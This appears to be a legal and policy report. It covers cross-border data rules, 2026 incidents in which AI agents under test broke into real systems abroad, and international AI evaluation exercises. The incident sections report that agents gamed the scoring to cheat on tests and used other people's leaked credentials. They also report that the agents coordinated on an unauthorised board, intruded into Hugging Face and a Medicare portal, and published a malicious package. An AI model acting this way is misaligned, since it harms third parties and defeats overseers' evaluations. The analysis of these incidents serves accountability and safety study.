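The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024) set China's current thresholds. These depend on how many people's data an organisation has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year, and on whether the data are sensitive, as medical records are. Giving someone abroad access to data stored in China also counts as sending the data abroad.

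| What the organisation sends abroad in the year | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people | None |
| Non-sensitive data on 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Non-sensitive data on 1 million people or more | Security assessment by the regulator |
| Sensitive data on 10,000 people or more | Security assessment by the regulator |
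| Important data, in any quantity | Security assessment by the regulator |

Operators of critical infrastructure need an assessment to export any personal data, apart from a few exemptions. An approval lasts three years. Whatever the procedure, the exporter must inform the people concerned, obtain their consent and assess the impact on them.

"Important data" are data that the state considers significant for national security, the economy or public health. Companies must identify and declare them, but they don't have to treat data as important for export purposes unless officials have told them to or published a notice saying the data are important. Pilot free trade zones may draw up their own lists of data that need an export procedure, and companies there can export anything else without one.

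The provisions also exempt foreign data that an organisation sends to China for processing and then back out, as long as the processor adds no Chinese personal or important data. A laboratory in Shanghai could turn Brazilian patient records into a simulated hospital and return it without any Chinese procedure. It would lose the exemption if it added the records of a few hundred local patients to improve the model. The exemption doesn't lift the sending country's restrictions. A German hospital would still need a GDPR route to Shanghai, and an American one would have to meet the CISA requirements if it sent more than 10,000 patients' records.

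### Twelve thousand patients from each country

Suppose a builder copies the records of 12,000 patients in each of Germany, the United States and China, and hosts the three mock hospitals in a data centre in Malaysia.

| Patients | Restriction on hosting in Malaysia | Number that triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| German | GDPR transfer rules, plus German law on health data in the cloud | 1 |
| American | None under the bulk data rule if the operator is Malaysian-owned; security requirements if it is at least half Chinese-owned | More than 10,000 |
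| Chinese | Security assessment | 10,000 |

If each hospital had 9,000 patients, the German hospital's position would be the same. The American hospital could use the Chinese-owned operator without meeting the security requirements, and the Chinese hospital would need only a standard contract or certification. Splitting 12,000 patients into two batches a few months apart wouldn't help the American builder, because the rule counts all dealings with the same operator over 12 months. The Chinese count restarts each January, but exporters may not divide a transfer to avoid an assessment.

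Synthetic patients help the builder most when they are generated in Germany. If the hospital group generates them on its own premises and they pass the anonymity test, it can send them to Malaysia or anywhere else. In the worked example, the supplier generates the patients in Israel, so the group has to transfer real records there first. Generating the patients is itself a use of health data, so the hospital group needs a legal basis for it.

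The answer is less certain in the United States, because the bulk data rule covers anonymised records. A synthetic record that corresponds to no real patient arguably isn't data about an American, but a lightly altered copy of a real patient's record still is. China's personal information law excludes data only if nobody can identify the person or reverse the anonymisation. Even then, officials could designate a detailed synthetic model of a region's health as "important data", since that category does not depend on identifying individuals.

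### The CLOUD Act and laws against disclosure

Even if the builder exports the records lawfully, a foreign government may still obtain them. The main American law here is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which grew out of a dispute over emails. In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's account, but Microsoft refused to hand over messages stored in Ireland. Congress passed the Act after the Supreme Court had heard the case, settling the question in the investigators' favour. The Act covers data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", even if it is stored abroad, but investigators still need a warrant or another legal order.

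If the German hospital runs its simulation with an American cloud company in Frankfurt, the company may receive such an order for the patient records. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Unless the company has another legal ground for handing over the records, it risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover if it complies with the American order. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that the American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval. He added that this had not happened.

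Under the CLOUD Act, a provider has 14 days to ask an American court to cancel or change an order about a foreign customer if complying would break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain and Australia have such agreements, and the United States opened talks with the EU in 2019. Without an agreement, a provider can only ask the judge to weigh the foreign law against American interests under older case law. The provider may well lose, because the Supreme Court held in 1987 that a French ban on disclosure did not deprive American courts of the power to order it.

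The conflict is sharper with China, whose Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign police or courts without official approval. Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud services in China through local companies that run the data centres, so they can argue that they don't control the data. An American judge would look at what access Amazon or Microsoft has in practice.

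A builder can reduce the risk by choosing a hosting provider with no American business, or one in a data embassy whose host state has agreed not to seize data. It can also encrypt the records and keep the keys, since the Act does not oblige providers to be able to decrypt what they store. However, a running simulation has to decrypt its own database to read it. In the worked example, the Malaysian operator is probably out of the Act's reach, but an American court could still order the Californian developer to produce any patient records that its agent copied into its logs.

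## Tests whose agents reached real systems in other countries

Data transfer rules apply to companies that decide to send records abroad, but in 2026 agents under test entered other organisations' computers without anyone deciding that they should. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government website, and agents from Anthropic, Meta and Google also got into systems outside their tests. The agent in the worked example does something similar when it signs in to a server in Australia.

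The isolation of the simulated environment failed at Hugging Face and in the tests that the Israeli supplier Irregular hosted. Several states could claim jurisdiction over such intrusions, but their hacking laws mostly require that a person intended to break in. Governments and victims have relied heavily on what the developers chose to tell them.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some of their safeguards so that the scores would show their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents entered Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, partly by using passwords and access keys that other people had exposed online.

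The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI says they were looking for the solutions. Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research then spent a total of six days at OpenAI, which they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents sharing an unauthorised message board. The agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. Neither account describes an attempt to make money or to harm Hugging Face.

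Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and said it had reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to discover that their own agents were responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed this publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. The European Commission later included the incident in its inquiries under the AI Act.

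The largest of the incidents was also one of the easiest for a single state to investigate, because the developer and the main victim are both American. But the agents used others' services too, including those of a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", where they stored stolen credentials. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to that company beyond the use of one customer's account. Since OpenAI did not name it, a foreign government can't tell from the technical report whether the company was one of its own.

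### Developers and the supplier Irregular

The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all involved Irregular's test environment. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta said in August that its AI had hacked another company. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. This Ukrainian report calls the Gemini incident the first known case, but Anthropic's earliest case probably preceded it.

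Anthropic's Mythos 5 model also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. Anyone in the world can download from PyPI. The owners of those systems could have been in many countries and may have had no dealings with Anthropic or Irregular.

A supplier that hosts an environment controls its network connections, and ITPro identified Irregular as the source of the misconfigurations. But the developer chooses which model to test and whether to turn off its safeguards, and it has the best record of what the agent was trying to do. The two companies can agree in their contract who pays for an accident, but this doesn't bind the victim, who can make a claim against either or both.

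Foreign police would probably find the supplier first. In the worked example, the agent's commands reach the Australian server from the mock hospital's machines in Israel, so the server's logs show an Israeli address. Only the Israeli supplier could tell the police which customer was using the environment. The agent's record of its reasoning would be with the Californian developer or on the rented chips in Malaysia. Police could therefore need evidence from three countries to establish what happened in one intrusion.

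### When the tester is a government

In July, agents that UK AISI was testing also acted on the live internet. OpenAI later said that incidents involving UK AISI and Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

International law treats the conduct of a state body like UK AISI as the United Kingdom's, even if an official exceeds instructions. If one of its AI agents entered a server in France, the French government could complain to London as well as open a police investigation. The two governments might disagree about whether Britain had broken any rule. In 2018 Britain's attorney general said he was not persuaded that international law specifically prohibits violating another state's sovereignty by cyber means, short of unlawful intervention in its affairs. France's position, published in 2019, is that another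 state's unauthorised entry into French systems may itself breach French sovereignty.

The owner of the French server would also find it harder to sue a government than a company, because states are generally immune from each other's courts for official acts. Courts disagree about whether hacking falls under an exception. In 2017 an American appeals court refused to hear a claim that Ethiopia had put spyware on a man's computer in Maryland, because the alleged wrong did not take place entirely in the United States. In 2022 the High Court in London allowed a spyware claim against Saudi Arabia to proceed.

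### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and failed. It then broke into an old statistics website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Researchers normally used the site to get aggregated figures on Medicare use, but the agent retrieved both public and non-public data.

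The government later released almost 100 pages of emails and messages to Parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct what happened between June and September.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
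| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, inform the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber intelligence agency) and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
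| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |
| 6 October | OpenAI testifies at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a rapid review |
| 23 November | The government releases the emails and messages |

OpenAI wrote to Services Australia 83 days after the intrusion and at least 29 days after recording the incident. The government took another nine days to inform its own leaders. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, about a week before the formal notice.

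OpenAI wrote in its email that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials, or kept any means of regaining access. Marles called the impact "relatively minor". By 6 October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public.

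Press reports differ on whether the breaches occurred during evaluation or training. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI said they occurred while it was evaluating the model. *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (CNA, 2026) says the model was in training. Evaluation is better supported because that account comes from OpenAI, although the company has also talked about adding precautions to its training environments.

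Either way, the model was unreleased and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. The Medicare agent's task was research on the live internet, whereas OpenAI had meant the Hugging Face agents to stay inside an isolated environment. OpenAI allowed the Medicare agent to visit government websites but did not intend it to get past their access controls.

### Why hacking laws fit these cases badly

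Most hacking laws can apply to an intrusion that starts abroad. Britain's Computer Misuse Act applies if either the accused or the target computer was in the United Kingdom. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act protects computers in the United States and foreign ones whose use affects American commerce or communications. American prosecutors could therefore consider a case in which a Californian company's agent broke into a computer in Canberra.

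Australia's Criminal Code applies if the result of the conduct occurs wholly or partly in Australia. If the conduct took place wholly abroad and the accused is not Australian, prosecutors need the attorney-general's consent. For the basic offence of unauthorised access, in section 478.1, they must prove three things:

- the person caused unauthorised access to restricted data, meaning data behind an access control
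- the person intended to cause that access
- the person knew that it was unauthorised

The Medicare files were behind access controls, and an engineer who starts an agent arguably causes what it does. But the engineer intended the agent to research medical spending, and it's hard to show that anyone at OpenAI intended it to enter the portal's private files or knew at the time that it was doing so.

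The American and British offences have similar requirements. Under the British law, the intent need not be directed at any particular computer. This helps prosecute a hacker who attacks machines at random, but is not much help in prosecuting a tester who intended the agent to attack only computers it had permission to attack.

A prosecutor could argue that developers knew what their agents were likely to do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had failed to act on several warnings. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw agents with forbidden internet access in late May. In late June, on-call staff investigated suspicious activity and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days later.

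Under the Australian code, a person also intends a result if aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A developer that repeats a test after seeing its agents break into strangers' systems every week might meet that standard. The warnings at OpenAI mostly concerned its own network, and the managers responsible for security did not understand their significance at the time. The warnings are evidence of carelessness, perhaps recklessness, but the basic access offence requires more than either.

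Prosecuting the company instead of an engineer doesn't remove the difficulty. The Australian code treats the acts of a company's "employee, agent or officer" as the company's own. An agent in this legal sense is someone with authority to act for the company, and a court is unlikely to count software as one. The prosecution must also show that the company authorised or permitted the offence, for example through a culture that tolerated lawbreaking.

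The 2001 Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, has the same gap. It requires its parties to criminalise intentional access "without right". Its rules on companies cover offences committed by a person in a leading position, or made possible by such a person's poor supervision. Both the access offence and the company rules are written for offences committed by a human being.

Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that OpenAI's models "went rogue", because the phrase shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment. They go too far in saying the models did what they had been instructed to do, since OpenAI had wanted the agents to find the flaws themselves, but they are right that people made the decisions that led to the intrusion. Those decisions are difficult for the law to address because they look like negligence,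 which the basic hacking offences do not punish.

The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics also reported that the agent had broken no current law. The police statement doesn't establish this, since it covers only why they had not investigated. Still, the need to prove intention makes a prosecution unlikely to succeed.

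### Getting evidence from another country

Hugging Face and Services Australia could each examine their own logs, which show what an agent did to their systems but not what instructions it had or what the developer's staff knew. Investigators need the developer's records for that, and these are usually outside the victim's country when the developer is foreign.

The Budapest Convention gives police several ways to ask for such records. Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel are all parties.

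1. Each party runs a contact point that is available at all hours, so that police can make an urgent request without going through diplomats.
2. A party can ask another to order a company to preserve data for at least 60 days. The other party normally can't refuse because the conduct isn't a crime under its own law.
3. The requesting state then sends a formal request for the data themselves. The other state may refuse if its own law or a treaty between the two allows it, for instance because the conduct is not a crime in both countries.
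4. Investigators may obtain data stored abroad without the other government's help if the data are public, or if someone with lawful authority over them consents.

The committee of the convention's parties found in 2014 that the third step normally took six months to two years. Preservation matters more in cases involving simulations than in many other criminal cases, because a developer may delete the record of a test or rebuild the environment within days.

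These channels all serve criminal investigations, so without an open investigation the Australian police had no basis for asking the United States to preserve OpenAI's logs. An official who considers an incident too minor to report to the police also gives up the main treaty route for finding out how serious it was.

Australia could also seek evidence through its CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, in force since January 2024, which lets Australian authorities send orders directly to American providers of communications and computing services. The agreement covers only crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the maximum for basic unauthorised access in Australia is two. It is also designed for data that a provider holds for its users, which doesn't describe OpenAI's record of its own test.

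In the worked example, the Australian police could use the convention to approach Israel and the United States. Malaysia had not joined by 2025, so a request about the rented chips would depend on other treaties or on goodwill. A United Nations convention on cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, could eventually cover more countries, but it needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

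### What Australia could and could not compel

The Australian Parliament asked for more evidence than the police did. *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that a Senate inquiry sent written requests to Altman and to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A second inquiry, by a joint committee of both houses, held the Sydney hearing. Altman declined to appear there, and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, from the United States.

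An Australian parliamentary committee can summon a person who is in Australia, and Parliament can fine or imprison someone who refuses, but neither can force an American in San Francisco to attend. If Kwon had stayed at home too, the committee could have questioned OpenAI's local employees, who probably knew much less.

Kwon apologised and said OpenAI's response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. He said nobody had called a minister because OpenAI's staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

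OpenAI had good commercial reasons to cooperate. It has staff and customers in Australia, and AI companies have been lobbying the Australian government to relax copyright law so that they can train models on Australian books and music. The government could use its influence over such matters without new legal powers.

Cooperation also gives the developer control over how outsiders investigate. Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI redacted their published report, though they say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they noted it. METR has called for independent investigations into what causes such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. These could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. None of the Australian powers described above would let officials carry one out at a developer's offices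 in California.

### Compensation

A victim can sue without waiting for the police. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims, but the claimant must prove a violation, which again raises the question of intent. The Act also doesn't allow claims for negligent software design, so a victim couldn't use it to sue a developer merely for building a badly behaved agent.

Negligence is a more natural claim, since the victim would argue that the developer or supplier had failed to take reasonable care in running a dangerous test. The victim's usual loss is the money it spends investigating and repairing its systems, and courts in many countries limit claims for financial loss without injury or property damage. In Australia the leading case is *Caltex Oil v The Dredge "Willemstad"* (1976), in which a dredger broke an oil pipeline under Botany Bay. Although Caltex didn't own the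 pipeline, the High Court let it recover the cost of transporting its oil another way, because those responsible should have known that Caltex in particular would suffer a loss.

By analogy, Services Australia could say that an agent with questions about Australian medical spending was likely to visit its website. Hugging Face could point out that OpenAI's agents had already misused exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. The owners of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package would have a weaker claim, because nobody could have predicted which systems would run it.

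Australian court rules allow a claimant to serve a foreign company when the damage occurred in Australia. A claimant that won damages there could try to collect from OpenAI's Australian assets. It could also ask a Californian court to recognise the judgment. American state courts often recognise foreign judgments for ordinary damages, but they generally don't enforce foreign fines.

Few victims are likely to sue over incidents as small as the Medicare one. The portal was due for retirement, and its data were not sensitive. A court case would cost far more than the repairs.

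### Duties to tell a foreign victim

OpenAI missed no clear legal deadline by waiting until September to tell Services Australia. Most laws on reporting security incidents put the duty on the organisation whose systems or data were affected. Under the GDPR, a company that discovers a breach of personal data it holds usually has 72 hours to tell its regulator. Australia's data breach law also puts the duty on whoever holds the personal information. Neither law requires an outsider whose software caused the breach to tell the victim.

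AI laws have started to require developers to report incidents to governments. The five-day reports under the EU's Code of Practice go to the AI Office. California's Senate Bill 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to a state agency. Its definition covers cases such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and the Medicare intrusion would probably not qualify. Neither the Code nor the California law requires a developer to tell an Australian ministry that an agent has accessed its files.

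If a five-day reporting rule had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, 24 days before it did. Services Australia could then have repaired or closed the portal that much sooner. During those 24 days, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

OpenAI seems to have followed the custom by which security researchers privately report software flaws. Its email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address meant for outsiders who find one. Researchers who report a flaw normally haven't already used it to read private files. The recipients took the email for an ordinary vulnerability report and marked the incident as low impact when they first escalated it.

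The custom also lets researchers delay publishing a flaw, and they often do so to give the owner time to fix it. On 18 September Services Australia's security chief said he would ask OpenAI not to make the breach public without mutual agreement. A developer and a victim may both prefer to keep a breach quiet, so a duty to tell the victim would not ensure that the public or other governments learn of it.

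OpenAI has since changed its practice. It says it errs "on the side of notification" even when it is unclear whether the information was meant to be public, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Kwon testified that real-time monitoring had let OpenAI alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. If he meant the New South Wales intrusion that OpenAI had announced a few days earlier, which dated from June, the 48 hours must have been counted from its discovery.

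Governments can also warn each other. The Budapest Convention lets a party send another party useful information from its own investigations without waiting for a request, but doesn't require it to. American officials couldn't have warned Canberra in August unless OpenAI had told them.

### Australia's planned rules

The rapid review's third recommendation is that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for cyber incidents that agents cause. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government published the recommendations but not the findings. The recommendations create no new duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out, although some headlines announced compulsory reporting. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled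 nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* explains that, for now, developers decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents.

The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, with a new regulator that could evaluate models and impose significant penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome mandatory reporting. Their support is understandable after the Medicare affair, since a fixed deadline would help them answer a minister who asked why they hadn't reported sooner.

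Officials are also considering an offence of failing to prevent an AI model from breaking the law. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if an associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Prosecutors do not have to prove that its managers knew about the bribe.

This approach avoids the problem of the engineer's intentions, but lawmakers couldn't copy the bribery offence unchanged. In a bribery case, the associate is a person who commits a crime. An AI agent can't be guilty of hacking under existing law, so a company would have no crime to prevent. The new offence would have to describe the result instead, such as an agent getting past an access control without permission. Courts would also have to decide what precautions are adequate for tests that developers are still learning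 to contain.

Australia could apply the offence to any developer whose agent enters an Australian computer. But extraditing a foreign developer's managers would normally require their conduct to be a crime in both countries, and neither California nor any other likely home jurisdiction punishes a company for failing to prevent a hack by its AI.

A reporting duty also has a weakness if the deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, because a developer that doesn't look for incidents can't miss the deadline. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it went back through old runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. By early October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on this review and using about 7,000 accelerators to search 50 petabytes of records. HeadTopics reported that companies making timely reports could expect some protection from penalties, which would encourage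 them to report what they find. To make them search, Australia would also need to require developers to keep and check the records of their runs, including runs that took place entirely outside Australia.

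## Joint testing and talks between governments

The police channels that Australia could have used after the Medicare breach require a criminal investigation, but governments also cooperate in ways that don't. Institutes from ten members test AI models together, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. Both arrangements are voluntary, and neither obliges a developer to hand over a model.

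### The network of AI institutes

Government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the network (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety and help governments understand the risks.

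After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate the group. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) pointed out that the new name omits "safety". Britain and the United States had already removed the word from the names of their own institutes.

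In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full ability and keep logs, so that results from different evaluators are easier to compare. Canada's institute argued separately for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding dangerous material such as hacking datasets. That is sensible, but it prevents countries outside the group from repeating some of the most important tests.

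In the worked example, the United States, Australia and the EU belong to the network, but Israel, where the mock hospital runs, and Malaysia, where the model runs, do not.

### The agent-testing exercise

The network has published three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025 and one on agents in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercise. The United States didn't take part in the third, although the testers used a version of a hacking benchmark that the US institute had built.

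Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report the third exercise. Its main purpose was to find out how to test agents. In the first of two strands, which Singapore led, two models acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Model A was large and closed, and Model B was smaller with open weights. The tasks were of three kinds:

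- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file the agent reads contains a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if it ignores the instruction and does the job.
- The user's request is vague or has a hidden danger, such as posting a set of tweets when one of them contains a password. The agent passes if it asks for clarification or leaves the password out.

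The tools were simulated, so an agent that "sent" money only called a program that returned a reply. This kept the agents from affecting real systems, as UK AISI's did a year later.

Two other models then judged what the agents had done. People who knew the languages labelled the same records, and their labels determined the pass rates.

| Measure | Range across the nine languages |
|---|---|
| Model A's pass rate | About 33% to 57% (mean 46%) |
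| Model B's pass rate | About 14% to 35% (mean 23%) |
| Judge C's disagreement with the human labels | 15% to 36% |
| Judge D's disagreement with the human labels | 23% to 41% |

Agents did slightly better in English overall, but this was true of Model A and not of Model B. The samples are too small to say much about individual languages. For a pass rate of 40% on 156 tasks, the usual margin of error is

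$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{156}} \approx 0.077$$

or about 8 percentage points either way, and the testers ran each combination only once. Translation added its own errors. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool, the agent could fail for a reason unrelated to safety. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in failures of execution, so a low pass rate partly measures clumsiness.

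The choice of evaluator made a large difference. Both judges disagreed with the human annotators most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and were usually more lenient. In one task the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the annotators.

Suppose human graders pass an agent on 35% of its tasks, and an automated judge disagrees with them on 36% of the tasks. If every disagreement favoured the agent, the judge's pass rate would be 71%. Real disagreements went both ways, so the error in the pass rate would be smaller, but two countries could still test the same agent in the same environment and reach different conclusions about whether it was safe.

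### How much the set-up mattered

In the second strand, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested the hacking ability of two open-weight models, E and F, on two benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). Each model had ten attempts at every task, and the institutes changed one setting at a time.

Most changes had little effect. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Model E did worse at higher temperatures, which make a model's output more random, while Model F hardly changed. Model E reached its text limit on about 81% of its failed Cybench tasks, but doubling the limit barely helped. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting, since both models did much worse on Cybench.

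Results also varied between identical attempts. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some tries and failed them on others. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If an agent succeeds on 20% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries is about 89%. One institute could accurately report a success rate of 20% and another 89% for the same agent. The second figure is closer to what a potential victim needs to know, because an attacker can keep trying.

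Some agents also recognised the simulation. One generated a fake identity for a social security application and added a warning about using such simulations responsibly. The testers counted at least two such cases for Model A and five for Model B in English alone. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Agreement between institutes would not remove this problem, since they could all measure the same misleading behaviour.

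### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues classified what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own instruments. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any exercise, so national wealth doesn't fully explain the division of work. The records don't show whether either country wanted a larger part.

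An institute in Kenya's position can improve a shared test, but it can't independently check the result or repeat the test after a model update without its own chips and access to the model. The strong models that are easiest to access are now mostly Chinese.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the model's weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability, which CAISI (2026) updated in August.

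The evaluators used two tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The Last Ones is UK AISI's 32-step cyber range. The evaluators compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models, and with the American models that were best at hacking.

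| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the figure of zero for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had completed it six and seven times. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

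The assessment has several limits:

- One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.
- The network had no defenders, did not penalise an agent for setting off alarms and contained a deliberate route for the attack.
- The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards, so they did not compare Kimi K3 with the versions that customers use.
- Because of the way the model was hosted, they ran only a selection of their tests. Its overall score rests on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than those of the other models.

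CAISI reports overall ability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A model with an even chance of solving a task would have a 91% chance if it gained 400 points, so an error that looks modest on the chart can be large in practice.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the assessment that the gap between open and closed models on hacking tasks is narrowing. The two tests show clear progress among open-weight models, but a comparison at one date can't show whether the gap is narrowing. Their claim that a small group of closed models is no longer alone in being able to complete such an attack is better supported.

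### Why open weights make foreign testing possible

The July assessment came before Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI planned to run its broader tests on Kimi K3 after the release, as it had with GLM-5.2. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence that lets others run the model on their own machines.

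An institute that has the model's weights doesn't need cooperation from Moonshot or Beijing. It can repeat a test as often as it likes on a fixed version, and can train away the safeguards to see what a criminal could do. The testing takes place in the institute's own country, so it needs no enforcement power in China.

Testing a large model requires chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100s, and a test needs working memory as well. Thirty-five H100s is less than 5% of the 758 that trigger the American rule on rentals, but more than some institutes have.

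A foreign institute can do this with a closed American model only if the developer consents, and the US government can also intervene, as it did in June 2026. Open weights allow testing only after a model's release.

### The US–China channel

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before President Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington. The two governments published the outcome on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

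| | White House | China's State Council |
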